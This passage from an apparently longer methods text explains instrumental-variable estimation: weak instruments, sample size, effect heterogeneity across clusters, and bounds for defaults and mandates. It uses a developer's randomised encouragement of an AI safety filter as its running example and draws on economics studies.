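Only the first interval includes zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to greater efficiency from adjustment and pair indicators, but the indicators cut the standard error by less than 1%. Adjusting for household characteristics improved precision more, by about as much as 15% more households would have. The 2SFE interval excludes zero mostly because its estimate happens to be 536 dirhams higher. MacKinnon and colleagues favour a slightly wider interval, based on the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, which would put the lower end of the 2SFE interval at about 40 dirhams.

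All four intervals include benefits from almost zero to about 70,000 dirhams. A developer with a similar result shouldn't claim that its filter works in one specification and fails in another.

### A small first stage and a weak instrument

Dividing by a first stage of 0.10 multiplies any error in the ITT by ten. In cluster A, the ITT of −0.4 points has a standard error of 0.22, so the LATE of −4 has a standard error of 2.2 and a 95% confidence interval from −8.3 to +0.3. Even with 60,000 users, the developer couldn't rule out that the filter has no effect.

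A weak instrument is a different problem, which arises when the first stage is small compared with its own standard error, so that chance could have produced much of it. The usual measure is the F-statistic, the squared ratio of the first stage to its standard error, and economists traditionally worry when it is below 10. In cluster A it is over 3,000, so the instrument is strong even though the LATE is imprecise.

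In an invented school, the developer encourages 400 of 800 pupils to adopt the filter. Of the encouraged pupils, 24 adopt it and 16 meet a harmful output. Of the others, 12 adopt it and 20 meet one. Exactly one adopter in each group meets a harmful output. The first stage is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5, so F is 4.2. The estimated LATE is −1 / 0.03 = −33 percentage points, but a few more or fewer adopters would change it greatly. With an instrument this weak, the ratio also tends towards the naive comparison of adopters with non-adopters, and the usual confidence interval is unreliable.

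The Anderson–Rubin interval avoids the division. If the true LATE is t, then the ITT minus t × π is zero. The developer can therefore test each candidate value:

1. Subtract t × D from every user's outcome.
2. Compare the average of the result between encouraged and other users.
3. Keep t if the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

The interval consists of all the values the procedure keeps. With several clusters, step 2 makes its comparison within clusters, and the standard error can be clustered or not, as before.

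In cluster A, the Anderson–Rubin interval is −8.3 to +0.3, the same as the ordinary one. In the school, the ordinary interval runs from −135 to +68 points, while the Anderson–Rubin interval runs from −891 to +103. No filter can change a harm rate by more than 100 points, so the Anderson–Rubin interval includes every possible effect and the study can't rule any of them out. If F is below 3.84, the Anderson–Rubin interval is unbounded on at least one side, which accurately reflects how little information the data contain.

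When we test t = 0, we subtract nothing from the outcome, so the Anderson–Rubin interval excludes zero exactly when the ITT is significant. The developer can therefore test whether the filter has any effect on compliers without estimating the first stage. If there are also few clusters, the developer can use Wang and Zhang's wild-bootstrap version of the test, which works even if the instrument is weak in every cluster.

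Even in large studies, results can depend on a single cluster or observation. Wang and Zhang cite a review by Young of 1,359 instrumental-variable regressions in 31 economics papers. In the average paper, removing one cluster or observation could lower F by 28% and make 38% of the significant results insignificant.

### How many users the study needs

Suppose 1% of users meet a harmful output and the developer wants to detect a fall to 0.5%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. With equal halves, the approximate number of users in each is

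n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / ITT²,

where p is the harm rate without the filter, 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. If every encouraged user adopts and nobody else does, the ITT is 0.005 and n is 2 × 0.0099 × 7.84 / 0.000025, or about 6,200. In general the ITT is π × LATE, so n is proportional to 1/π².

| First stage | ITT | Users in each half |
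|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.5 points | 6,200 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 25,000 |
| 20% | −0.1 | 155,000 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 620,000 |
| 5% | −0.025 | 2.5 million |

The formula uses the baseline variance for both halves, which overstates the number of users needed somewhat at full adoption and hardly at all at 10% adoption. It also assumes a perfect judge. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the study would need nearly three times as many users. Randomising whole schools would multiply the number again, by six in the earlier example.

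Cluster A would need about 72,000 users in each half to detect its 4-point effect with 80% power. It has 30,000 in each half, so its chance of detecting the effect is slightly below 50%. An estimate would have to be below about −4.3 points to show a significant reduction, so every such estimate would overstate the true effect. The compliers' harm rate is 6% without the filter, and even if the filter cut this to zero, the test would have slightly less than 80% power.

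### Getting more out of the same users

Stronger encouragement improves precision most. Doubling the number of users divides the standard error by 1.4, while doubling the first stage halves it. A preset that raises adoption by 65 points would reduce the required sample size in the table from 620,000 to about 15,000, but the estimate would then describe the preset's compliers instead of the prompt's.

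A longer study can also help, because more users will see a harmful output. If 4% see one over the longer period instead of 1%, and the filter still halves the rate, the developer needs about 150,000 users in each group when the first stage is 10%.

If users' outcomes, age and hours of use, all measured before the lottery, together explain 10% of the variance in harm, adjusting for them reduces the standard error as much as adding about 11% more users. Rare harms are hard to predict, so the developer shouldn't count on a much larger gain.

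The developer can also predict who will respond to the prompt, as the Moroccan study did with likely borrowers. Suppose 18% of people who have opened the settings page before are compliers, compared with 2% of everyone else, and the two groups are equally large. The first group then contains nine tenths of the compliers, and the overall first stage is 10 percentage points. A study of everybody needs about 1.24 million users. A study of only the first group needs about 384,000, which the developer could find in an app with 770,000 users.

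To avoid reintroducing self-selection, the prediction has to use records from before the lottery and a model trained on a pilot or on other users.

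## Finding out how the effect differs between clusters

In the three-deployment example, the filter helps compliers in the coding assistant far less than those in the chat app. In a real study, the developer would have only estimates of these effects, and should check whether the data show a difference at all before trying to explain it.

### A ratio and an interval for each cluster

With a few large clusters, the developer can divide the ITT by the first stage in each one and put an interval around each ratio:

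| | LATE | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumer chat | −4 | 2.19 | −8.3 to +0.3 |
| B: coding assistant | −0.5 | 0.26 | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| C: tutoring | −2 | 1.61 | −5.2 to +1.2 |

The difference between A and B is 3.5 points, with a standard error of √(2.19² + 0.26²) = 2.2, so it could easily be due to chance. People often compare whether each result is statistically significant instead of comparing the estimates. If B's result had been just significant and A's hadn't, someone would probably have concluded that the filter works only in the coding assistant, even though its estimated effect there is an eighth of its estimated effect in A.

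A joint test checks whether a single effect, t, could fit every cluster. If the effect were t in every cluster, each cluster's ITT would be t times its first stage, apart from chance variation, so the clusters would fall near a straight line through the origin on a graph of ITT against first stage.

1. For a candidate t, calculate ITT − t × π in each cluster and divide it by its standard error.
2. Square the results and add them up.
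3. Find the t that makes this total smallest.
4. Compare the total with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one.

In the example, the best-fitting t is −0.58 points and the total is 3.3. The total is below 5.99, the threshold for three clusters, so the test doesn't reject equal effects (p = 0.19), although the true effects differ by a factor of eight. The developer would need about 290,000 users instead of 100,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

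### Why estimates vary more than effects

The joint test needs many users in each cluster. With many small clusters, it is better to estimate how widely the effects vary, but the spread of the estimated effects is a misleading measure of that variation.

In an invented example, 40 schools have 1,000 pupils each, and half the pupils in each school are encouraged to use the safety feature. Encouragement lowers the true harm rate from 4% to 3.5% in every school, so the ITT is always −0.5 points. Each school's estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points. The 40 estimates will typically run from about −3.1 to +2.1 points, and encouragement will seem to have increased harm in about a third of the schools, even though all of this variation is noise. Dividing the estimates by a first stage of 25% would make the variation four times as large.

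The remedy is to subtract the noise:

variance of true effects ≈ variance of estimates − average squared standard error.

If the true ITTs had a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimates would have a variance of about 1 + 1.44 = 2.44, or a standard deviation of 1.56. Subtracting the sampling variance of 1.44 from the variance of the estimates recovers the true variance of 1.

In *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments with few units*, de Chaisemartin and Deeb (2024) adapt this old correction to experiments with many small sites. They apply it to a French experiment in which either the public employment service or a private company offered intensive counselling to job seekers at about 200 employment offices. Six months later, the public offer had raised employment by an average of 2.4 percentage points and the private offer by 1.9. After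 the correction, the standard deviation of the effects across offices was 9.2 points for the public programme and 8.5 for the private one. If the effects follow a bell curve, each programme lowered employment in about two fifths of the offices.

The correction needs at least two encouraged and two unencouraged users in every cluster, since a single user can't show how much users vary, so it doesn't work when the clusters are matched pairs. A developer that wants to study variation between very small groups should use blocks of at least four. The formula also treats the users as a sample from a larger population. If the developer cares only about these users, the usual standard errors tend to be too large, and subtracting them can understate the spread.

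For LATEs there is a further difficulty, because a small cluster's ratio and its standard error can be enormous if the estimated first stage happens to be near zero. De Chaisemartin and Deeb avoid the ratios by working with ITT − t × π, which equals π × (LATE − t). This is a simple difference between the two halves, so the noise correction applies to it. They then calculate

spread of LATEs = average of (ITT − t × π)² / average of π²,

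with both averages corrected for noise and t set to the average LATE under the same weights. The result is a variance in which each cluster counts in proportion to its squared first stage. If the developer encouraged half of every cluster in the three-deployment example, the corresponding standard deviation would be 0.95 points. Counting every complier equally would give 1.49, because squaring the first stages puts most of the weight on the coding assistant. The method also gives a lower bound for the complier-weighted figure, which in this case is 0.78.

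### Random-coefficient models and shrinkage

Another approach is to fit a random-coefficient model, which treats each cluster's first stage and LATE as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. The model estimates the average and spread of both, and shows whether clusters with more compliers also tend to have larger effects. Raudenbush, Reardon and Nomi set out models of this kind for multisite trials in 2012.

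*Inputs in the Production of Early Childhood Human Capital* (Walters, 2015) uses one to study Head Start, a US preschool programme for children from low-income families. Walters estimates that the effect on cognitive skills has a standard deviation across centres of 0.18 test-score standard deviations, which is more than researchers typically find between teachers or schools. De Chaisemartin and Deeb report that when Walters applied the simple noise correction to the centres' LATE estimates, he got a negative variance, which is impossible. Assuming a bell curve avoids such results, but the answer then depends partly on that assumption, which may not be testable with the data.

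Once the developer has an estimate of the spread, it can improve each cluster's own estimate by pulling it towards the average:

shrunken estimate = average + k × (cluster's estimate − average),

k = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + squared standard error).

If the true ITTs in the 40 schools had a standard deviation of 1 point, k would be 1 / 2.44 = 0.41. An estimate of −3.1 would shrink to −1.6, and one of +2.1 would shrink to +0.6. For a much larger school with a standard error of 0.4, k would be 0.86, so its estimate would move only 14% of the way toward the average.

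Shrinkage reduces the typical error by assuming that an unusual cluster is probably an ordinary one with unusual luck. That is risky for a school where the filter seems to increase harm, so the developer should read some of that school's transcripts whatever the shrunken estimate is. The developer also shouldn't use the shrunken estimates to describe how much effects vary, because the estimates vary less than the true effects do. In the 40 schools, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.64 points, compared with 1 point for the true effects.

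None of this is much use with three deployments, since you can learn very little about the shape of a distribution from three numbers. In de Chaisemartin and Deeb's simulations, intervals for the spread were sometimes slightly too narrow even with 50 or 100 sites, though a bootstrap largely fixed this.

### What the gap between pooled 2SLS and 2SFE detects

Zhao and colleagues propose a test that looks as if it should settle whether the clusters differ. If they are all alike, pooled 2SLS and 2SFE estimate the same LATE and should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

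t = (pooled estimate − 2SFE estimate) / standard error of the difference,

and a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence that the clusters aren't alike. To get the standard error, the developer calculates how much each cluster contributes to the error of each estimate, subtracts one contribution from the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

But clusters can differ in many ways, including how much harm their users would encounter without the feature. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation of a treatment that does nothing, even the smaller of the two gaps in baseline outcomes made the test reject in 99.7% of runs, with an average t of about 4.9. Because the treatment had no effect in any cluster, it would always have been wrong to conclude from a rejection that the effect varied.

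The test can also miss real differences in the filter's effect between clusters. If the developer encourages exactly half the users in every cluster, the test statistic is 0/0, however much the effect varies. If the developer instead tosses a coin for each user, the share encouraged differs slightly between clusters by chance and the statistic can be computed, but in large clusters the test has almost no power to detect differences in effects.

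The Moroccan microcredit data are close to this case, since one village in each pair got the loan promotion. In those data, t was 0.18. That is very little evidence about whether loans helped some places more than others, because the design would have kept the two estimates close together even if they did.

The test is useful as a warning against reporting a pooled estimate. A developer that already uses 2SFE doesn't need the warning and should use the methods described earlier to learn about effects.

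### Why the effects might differ

If a larger study confirms the difference between the three deployments, one possible explanation is that the filter works differently in them, for instance because its designers trained it on casual conversation and it misses harmful code. Another is that the compliers are different kinds of people, and a third is that the developer measures harm differently across the deployments.

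Differences in measurement are the easiest to check. Before comparing clusters, the developer should correct each cluster's results for the judge's error rates in that cluster. It should also make sure that "harmful" and "adopted" have the same definitions in every cluster. For example, a tutoring service that counts writing a pupil's essay as harm is measuring a different outcome from services that don't.

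Comparing compliers is harder, because the developer can't pick them out individually. It can still work out how common any trait is among them, provided it recorded the trait before the lottery:

share of compliers with the trait = share of users with the trait × first stage among those users / overall first stage.

For example, the developer could look at users who asked about drugs or mental health in the month before the study:

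| | Share of users | First stage among them | Overall first stage | Share of compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumer chat | 20% | 25 points | 10 points | 50% |
| B: coding assistant | 2% | 50 points | 50 points | 2% |
| C: tutoring | 10% | 50 points | 30 points | 17% |

Suppose that, in the chat app, the filter cuts harm by 7 points among compliers with this trait and by 1 point among the others. Half of the compliers have the trait, so the average effect is −4. With the same two effects and the tutoring service's compliers, the average would be (1/6 × −7) + (5/6 × −1) = −2, which matches the effect there. The make-up of the compliers therefore accounts for the whole difference between the chat app and the tutoring service. For the coding assistant, the same calculation gives −1.1, more than twice the actual −0.5, so something besides the make-up of the compliers must be making the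 effect smaller there.

Sometimes the developer knows how common each type of complier is in each cluster but can't estimate the types' effects separately. *Identifying and Estimating Principal Causal Effects in Multi-site Trials* (2018) deals with this by writing each site's LATE as a mixture:

cluster LATE = (1 − share) × effect on one type + share × effect on the other + a deviation particular to the cluster.

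Fitting a line through the clusters' LATEs and shares then gives both effects. The line through A and C gives −1 at a share of zero and −7 at a share of one. With many clusters, this works if the share is unrelated to how well the filter works for each type of complier. Including the coding assistant, for example, would distort the line because it has both the smallest share and an unusually small effect.

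Compliers can also differ in what they would have had without the feature. Walters (2014), an earlier version of the same study, found that Head Start centres had smaller effects when they drew more of their children from other preschools. Similarly, a filter will add little for staff whose employer already screens what the model sends them. Observed characteristics of the Head Start centres, such as whether they offered full-day care, explained only about a third of the variation in effects, so a developer shouldn't expect to explain all the variation in its own feature's effects.

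If the developer tests two safety features in the same clusters, it can check whether they work best in the same places. Different organisations ran the two French counselling programmes, but both tended to do better in the same offices, which suggests that something about the offices or their job seekers mattered. This comparison also needs a noise correction, because both programmes' estimates in each office use the same control group. If that group does badly by chance, both programmes look better there than they are.

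### Equal in proportion, unequal in points

The unexplained difference in the coding assistant may come from its low level of harm. Here are possible harm rates among compliers in the three deployments:

| | Without the filter | With the filter | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumer chat | 6% | 2% | −4 | −67% |
| B: coding assistant | 0.75% | 0.25% | −0.5 | −67% |
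| C: tutoring | 3% | 1% | −2 | −67% |

In every deployment, the filter protects two thirds of the compliers who would otherwise receive a harmful output. It protects fewer people per thousand in the coding assistant because fewer are at risk. No filter could cut the rate of harm there by 4 percentage points, because the rate without the filter is below 4%.

Both descriptions are correct. The developer can use the change in points to estimate how many people the filter protects. The relative change is better evidence of whether the filter itself works differently across clusters, and it may be a better guide to a new deployment with a different level of harm.

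The relative change is harder to estimate, however. *Causal Risk Ratios in AB Tests with One Sided Non-Compliance* (Pananos, 2023) shows how to estimate it when nobody in the control group can use the feature. The outcome rate among adopters is then the compliers' rate with the feature, and subtracting the LATE gives their rate without it, which in cluster A is 2 − (−4) = 6%.

His real example is an optional video at the software company Zapier, which only 219 of 5,036 users in the treatment group watched. Of those who watched, 33.8% had the outcome. The estimated LATE was 25.6 points, so their estimated rate without the video was 8.2%, which gives a risk ratio of 4.1. (The post gives 2.56 because of a mistyped digit in the denominator.) But because so few users watched the video, the LATE has a standard error of about 23 points, and the 8.2% is very imprecise. When Pananos resampled the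 data, some of the estimated rates were negative. He suggests that it may be best not to estimate risk ratios from such experiments at all.

Cluster A, with 60,000 users, isn't much better. Its LATE interval of −8.3 to +0.3 points corresponds to anything from an 81% cut to an 18% increase.

False alarms also distort relative effects. If the judge misses some harmful outputs but raises no false alarms, it lowers both rates by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. But with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the 67% cut would appear as 55% in the chat app and 25% in the coding assistant, where most of the flags would be false.

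Plotting each cluster's estimated effect against the harm rate in its unencouraged half is a misleading way to check whether effects are larger where there is more harm, because that harm rate is also used to calculate the effect. A school whose unencouraged pupils happen to do badly will have both a high harm rate and a large apparent benefit. In the 40 schools, which all have the same true harm rate and the same true effect, the fitted line would show about one extra point of benefit for every extra point of harm. De Chaisemartin and Deeb give a corrected regression and use it to find that both French programmes did more in offices where job seekers would otherwise have done worse. For the private programme, how job seekers would otherwise have done explains almost half of the variation in the effect. A developer can also compare effects with harm rates from before the study, which don't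 share the same errors.

### An average that may hide a reversal

*Generative AI in Action* reports striking evidence from an experiment at Alibaba that the same AI tool can help some people and harm others. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 new customer service agents to have access to an AI assistant for four weeks. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, and agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. They used it in 29% of their chats on an average day. Using access as the instrument, the researchers estimate that always using the assistant, rather than never using it, raised customers' ratings by 0.18 on a five-point scale.

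They then divided the agents into fifths according to their average rating before the experiment:

| Fifth | Share of chats with AI | Rating before and during, agents with access | Estimated effect of access | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39% | 2.18 → 2.98 | +0.81 | +2.14 |
| Second | 25% | 2.88 → 3.15 | +0.19 | +0.64 |
| Middle | 22% | 3.27 → 3.41 | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 → 3.67 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
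| Highest | 18% | 4.01 → 3.85 | −0.28 | −1.51 |

On these figures, the assistant greatly helped the weakest agents but worsened the service of the top fifth. The researchers suggest that it disrupted the best agents' habits. Agents handle several chats at once, and when those in the top fifth used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly.

But some of this pattern may be regression to the mean. An agent with a very low average in one month has probably had some bad luck, and will tend to do better the next month with or without AI. Agents at the top will tend to do worse. Comparing agents who had access with control agents in the same fifth would remove this, because both groups' ratings would drift in the same way. The paper lists controls for individual agents, days and working conditions, but no separate trend for each fifth. The estimated effects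 of access are also suspiciously close to the simple before-and-after changes, which are +0.80 in the lowest fifth and −0.16 in the highest.

The results for repeat contacts are less vulnerable to this problem, because the researchers didn't sort agents by repeat contacts. Among the top fifth of agents, using the assistant raised the share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days by an estimated 4.1 percentage points. The other fifths showed no significant effect. However, the difference between the top and bottom fifths is significant only at the 10% level. The experiment is good evidence that an average effect of +0.18 could include an effect in the opposite direction for some agents, but weaker evidence about how large that opposite effect was.

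A developer could easily make the same mistake with a safety feature. If it ranks schools by last month's harm and follows only those with the feature, the worst schools will seem to improve and the best will seem to get worse. The developer should instead compare encouraged and unencouraged users within each group of schools.

### Searching for subgroups after the fact

Alibaba's researchers looked at one natural division of their agents. A developer disappointed by the average effect could try dozens of divisions, such as by age, country, device, subscription and time of day. If the filter does nothing and the developer tests 20 separate subgroups at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding a statistically significant effect in at least one. The developer can usually then think of a reason why the filter would work in that subgroup, even though the result arose by chance.

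Differences between subgroups are also much harder to detect than an average effect. If the developer splits cluster A into two equal halves, each half's LATE has a standard error of about 3.1 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 4.4. The effects would have to differ by about 12 points for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the compliers' harm rate without the filter is only 6%. Any statistically significant difference between the halves would therefore be due to chance or much larger than the true difference.

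The developer should choose a few subgroups before the study, for reasons it can write down, and test the *difference* between their effects. If it runs eight such tests, a simple correction is to require each p-value to be below 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006. The developer can still explore the data afterwards, but should treat anything it finds as an idea to test on new users.

One way to guard against false discoveries is to search for differences in one part of the data and test them in the rest, but this reduces precision. De Chaisemartin and Deeb compared a machine-learning method that splits the sample with their own test of whether effects vary between offices, which uses all the data. Their test gave p-values of 0.011 for the public programme and 0.0004 for the private one, while the split-sample method gave 0.23 and 0.06. If the developer defines its clusters before the lottery, it doesn't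 need to search for groups, so it can use all its data to test whether the effect varies between clusters.

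## Using the estimate to decide on defaults and mandates

After its study, a developer might keep showing the prompt, turn the filter on by default, or turn it on for everyone and remove the switch. These decisions change the outcomes of different people, so they need different numbers. In cluster A, the chat app where the prompt persuaded 10% of users and nobody else had the filter, they are as follows:

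| Decision | Whose outcomes change | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep showing the prompt | Compliers | The ITT, −0.4 points |
| Turn the filter on by default | Everyone who would leave it on | The ITT from a randomised preset |
| Turn it on for everyone | Compliers and never-takers | The effect on both groups |

Prompting all 60,000 users instead of none would spare about 240 of them a harmful output, which the developer can work out without the LATE. The LATE of −4 points shows how much the filter helped the people who used it because of the prompt, which is useful for deciding whether to improve the filter or the prompt. Neither figure is enough to decide on a mandate, because nine tenths of the people a mandate would affect are never-takers.

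A mandate would change nothing for any always-takers in an app, since they already have the filter on. They matter if the developer is considering withdrawing the filter, but the study can't show how they would do without it.

### The users who decline

In cluster A's unencouraged half, 2,400 users receive a harmful output, and 2,220 of them are never-takers. Some people decline a filter because they never read banners. Others, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, may decline it because it would interrupt their work. But people who want what the filter blocks have an obvious reason to decline it, so an encouragement study may never cover the people whose use of the filter would reduce harm the most.

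The filter might do more for never-takers than for compliers, because never-takers have more harm to prevent, or it might do nothing for them, because they look for ways round it. As *Labour by Design* (2022) points out, data alone can never settle which is true, so a larger study of the same kind wouldn't help.

The developer can still work out limits. Compared with prompting nobody, a mandate would change the overall harm rate by

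(0.10 × −4) + (0.90 × effect on never-takers).

The first term is −0.4 points. Never-takers have a harm rate of 8.2% without the filter, so the filter could at most remove all 8.2 points for them, which would contribute −7.4 points to the overall rate. If the filter never causes harm, its smallest possible effect on them is zero. A mandate would then change the overall rate by between −7.8 and −0.4 points.

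Without that assumption, the filter could harm every never-taker, and the upper limit is +82.2 points. That much harm is implausible, but the data alone don't rule it out.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) studies limits of this kind for policies such as releasing every defendant before trial. The instrument is the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others. For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest version of the calculation uses only the counts of people who received the treatment. In cluster A's encouraged half, 60 of the 30,000 users adopted the filter and were harmed, and 2,940 adopted it and weren't. The harm rate under a mandate must be at least 60 / 30,000 = 0.2% and at most 1 − 2,940 / 30,000 = 90.2%. Subtracting the current 8.0% again gives −7.8 and +82.2 percentage points.

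They also prove that assuming there are no defiers doesn't narrow the limits for a policy that treats everyone. A developer worried about defiers has good reason to distrust its LATE but can still use these limits if the lottery was fair and the exclusion restriction holds.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range, so that readers can see which one is doing the work. For cluster A:

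| Assumption about never-takers | Change in overall harm rate under a mandate |
|---|---|
| None | −7.8 to +82.2 points |
| The filter raises their harm rate by at most 1 point | −7.8 to +0.5 |
| The filter never causes harm | −7.8 to −0.4 |
| It never causes harm, and cuts their rate by at most two thirds, as for compliers | −5.3 to −0.4 |
| It never causes harm, and cuts their rate by at most 4 points, as for compliers | −4.0 to −0.4 |
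| It cuts their rate by exactly 4 points | −4.0 |

A developer that says the filter cuts harm by 4 points and should therefore be compulsory is making the assumption in the last row, often without noticing. "Never causes harm" is easier to defend, but it isn't guaranteed to hold, because a refusal could lead someone to rephrase a question five times and get a worse answer than the original question would have produced.

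These ranges leave out chance error. Allowing for it, the range under "never causes harm" becomes roughly −8.1 to 0.

One way to check whether never-takers resemble compliers is to compare their harm rates without the filter. *An introduction to flexible methods for policy evaluation* (2019) lists several formal tests of this kind, along with the corresponding comparison of compliers and always-takers when both have the treatment. In cluster A the rates are 6% for compliers and 8.2% for never-takers, but the 2.2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3, so even a sample of 60,000 users is too small to show whether the groups differ. Equal rates wouldn't be strong evidence that the filter affects both groups equally, because two people can run the same risk without a filter and react very differently to having one.

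### Stronger encouragement

The range without any assumptions is always as wide as the share of never-takers, so a stronger encouragement narrows it. Suppose the developer adds a third random group to cluster A, whose accounts start with the filter on:

| | Filter on | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0% | 8.0% |
| Prompt | 10% | 7.6% |
| Preset | 60% | 6.1% |

If everyone who accepts the prompt would also keep the preset, the additional 50% are people who would ignore the prompt but keep the preset. The filter's average effect on them is (6.1 − 7.6) / (0.60 − 0.10) = −3 points. *Nested Instrumental Variables Analysis* (2024) calls such people "switchers" and sets out the conditions for estimating this effect.

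The developer can also look at the 40% who turn the preset off. If 11% of them receive a harmful output, they account for 4.4 of the original 8.0 points of harm. Assuming the filter never causes harm, a mandate would change the overall rate by between −6.3 and −1.9 points. The default alone would achieve the −1.9, so the case for adding a mandate depends entirely on what the filter would do for the people who turn it off.

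*Long-run Consequences of Health Insurance Promotion When Mandates are Not Enforceable* (2018) reports on an experiment in Ghana that assigned health insurance subsidies at random. In the short run, 27% of the control group enrolled. A subsidy of one third of the cost raised enrolment by 39 percentage points, two thirds by 48, and the full cost by 54, so almost a fifth of people didn't enrol even when insurance was free. The long-run effects were much smaller, between 14 and 19 points, and didn't clearly differ between subsidy levels. Encouraging a safety feature may likewise leave some deployments without it, and a setting people accept in the first week may be off a year later.

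### Marginal treatment effects

The economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil developed a way to relate the effects estimated from encouragements of different strengths. Their method treats users as ranked from 0 to 1 by their reluctance to use the filter. If 10% of users adopt the filter under a weak encouragement and 60% under a stronger one, the adopters are those ranked below 0.10 and below 0.60, respectively. The marginal treatment effect at a given rank is the filter's average effect on users at that rank, and a LATE is the average of these effects over the ranks of users who adopt the filter because of the encouragement.

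In the example, the marginal effects average −4 points between ranks 0 and 0.10, and −3 between 0.10 and 0.60. A mandate would add the ranks from 0.60 to 1. If the marginal effects follow a straight line, the line passes through −4 at rank 0.05 and −3 at rank 0.35, the midpoints of the first two ranges, and reaches −1.5 at rank 0.80, the midpoint of the added range. The mandate would then contribute 0.40 × −1.5 = −0.6 points, bringing the total across all ranks to −2.5.

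But the data don't cover that range. If the filter instead halved the 11% harm rate of the most reluctant users, the total would be −4.1.

The method is more reliable for small changes. Heckman (2022), in *What Does IV Estimate?*, notes that many proposed policies are incremental, and that a marginal version of the policy effect is enough to evaluate them. A developer considering one more reminder needs to know the filter's effect for people who are already nearly persuaded to use it, not for those who would resist it.

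Even then, the ranking has to stay the same under the new policy, an assumption known as policy invariance. Kolesár and colleagues consider this assumption implausible in many settings. For example, someone who ignores every banner but never changes a default would rank as very reluctant when a banner encourages use, but hardly reluctant when the feature is on by default.

A policy that increases use without requiring it everywhere can be harder to evaluate than a mandate. Using data on New York bail judges, and assuming only random assignment and the exclusion restriction, Kolesár and colleagues get informative limits for a policy of releasing everyone. But if a quota made the stricter 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%, they could not get informative limits on misconduct among the newly released defendants, because the data don't show whom those judges would choose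 to release.

Similarly, suppose a campaign raises adoption in cluster A from 10% to 30%, and the filter never causes harm. The new adopters could include all of the never-takers who would have received a harmful output, or none of them. The range is −7.8 to −0.4 points, the same width as for a mandate, although the campaign reaches far fewer people.

### A small randomised mandate

Imposing a mandate on a small random group for a few weeks is the most direct way to learn what it would do. Since everyone in the group has the filter, the first stage is 100%, and the study can be much smaller. Detecting a fall of 2.5 percentage points from 8% with 80% power takes about 1,850 users in each half, compared with about 72,000 for cluster A's encouragement study.

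The developer can test the filter on never-takers by first prompting everyone, then locking the filter on for a random half of those who decline. The difference in harmful outputs between the two halves estimates the missing term in the formula above. People who declined will resent the lock more than most, which makes more work for the developer's support staff. Their resentment doesn't undermine the estimate, because a real mandate would annoy them too.

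A trial of a randomised mandate must account for users who leave, as any other trial must. Suppose a mandate drives away 3,000 never-takers from every 30,000 users in cluster A, and that 900 of them would have met a harmful output in the app without the mandate. Among the never-takers who stay, the mandate halves the number harmed, from 1,320 to 660. Another 60 compliers are harmed despite the filter, which brings the total to 720 users, or 2.4% of the original 30,000. The developer would record a fall of 5.6 percentage points, but if the 900 get the same outputs from another chatbot, the real fall is 2.6 points.

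Some consequences appear only when everyone has the filter. Probably nobody will write a guide to getting round it if only a few thousand users can't turn it off, but someone will if millions can't, and the guide will help even people who would never have found a workaround themselves. A mandate could also have extra benefits. In a school, for example, pupils could no longer get round the filter by asking a friend who doesn't have it.

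Economists have measured such effects. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes a study by Crépon and colleagues that varied the share of job seekers assigned to a training programme in different labour markets. The programme seemed to work better where fewer people were assigned to it, which suggests that some trainees got jobs at the expense of people without training. A small trial would not have detected this. A developer with many deployments can likewise vary the share of users under the mandate, or impose it on whole deployments at random, but neither design would measure the effect of a workaround that spreads across the internet.

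### The dispute over the LATE

Economists have disagreed for years about whether an average for compliers is worth having. Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, imagines the World Bank asking whether new railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. An instrument, such as a city's designation as a special infrastructure zone, gives the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation. Neither the Bank nor the government has any particular reason to want that average. Deaton objects that researchers have some control over which effect they estimate, but they let the instrument determine it and then claim that the result is what they were looking for.

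Deaton objects to averaging over a group that nobody defined in advance instead of finding out why the effect varies. He doesn't object to the estimate being local.

Heckman and Urzua (2010), in *Comparing IV with structural models*, argue that researchers should choose an estimator by how well it answers a well-posed question with minimal assumptions. A lecture version, *Comparing IV With Explicitly Formulated Economic Structural Models* (2021), shows how a LATE can combine people who gave up different alternatives. In a chat app, half of the compliers might have had no protection before, and the filter cuts their harm rate by 5 points. The other half might have dropped a stricter blocker from another company, and their harm rate rises by 5 points, so the LATE is zero. A developer that saw only the LATE might abandon the filter, when it could have kept it for unprotected users and told the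 others to keep their stricter blocker.

In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) replies to earlier versions of both papers. He agrees that compliers are often not the group researchers set out to study, but says that whether they are the right group depends on the question. In the Vietnam draft example, they are the right group if the aim is to compensate men whom the lottery forced to serve, but not if the question is about a future universal draft. He argues that a credible estimate for some people is better than an unreliable one for everybody, and that researchers should keep the assumptions behind the two separate.

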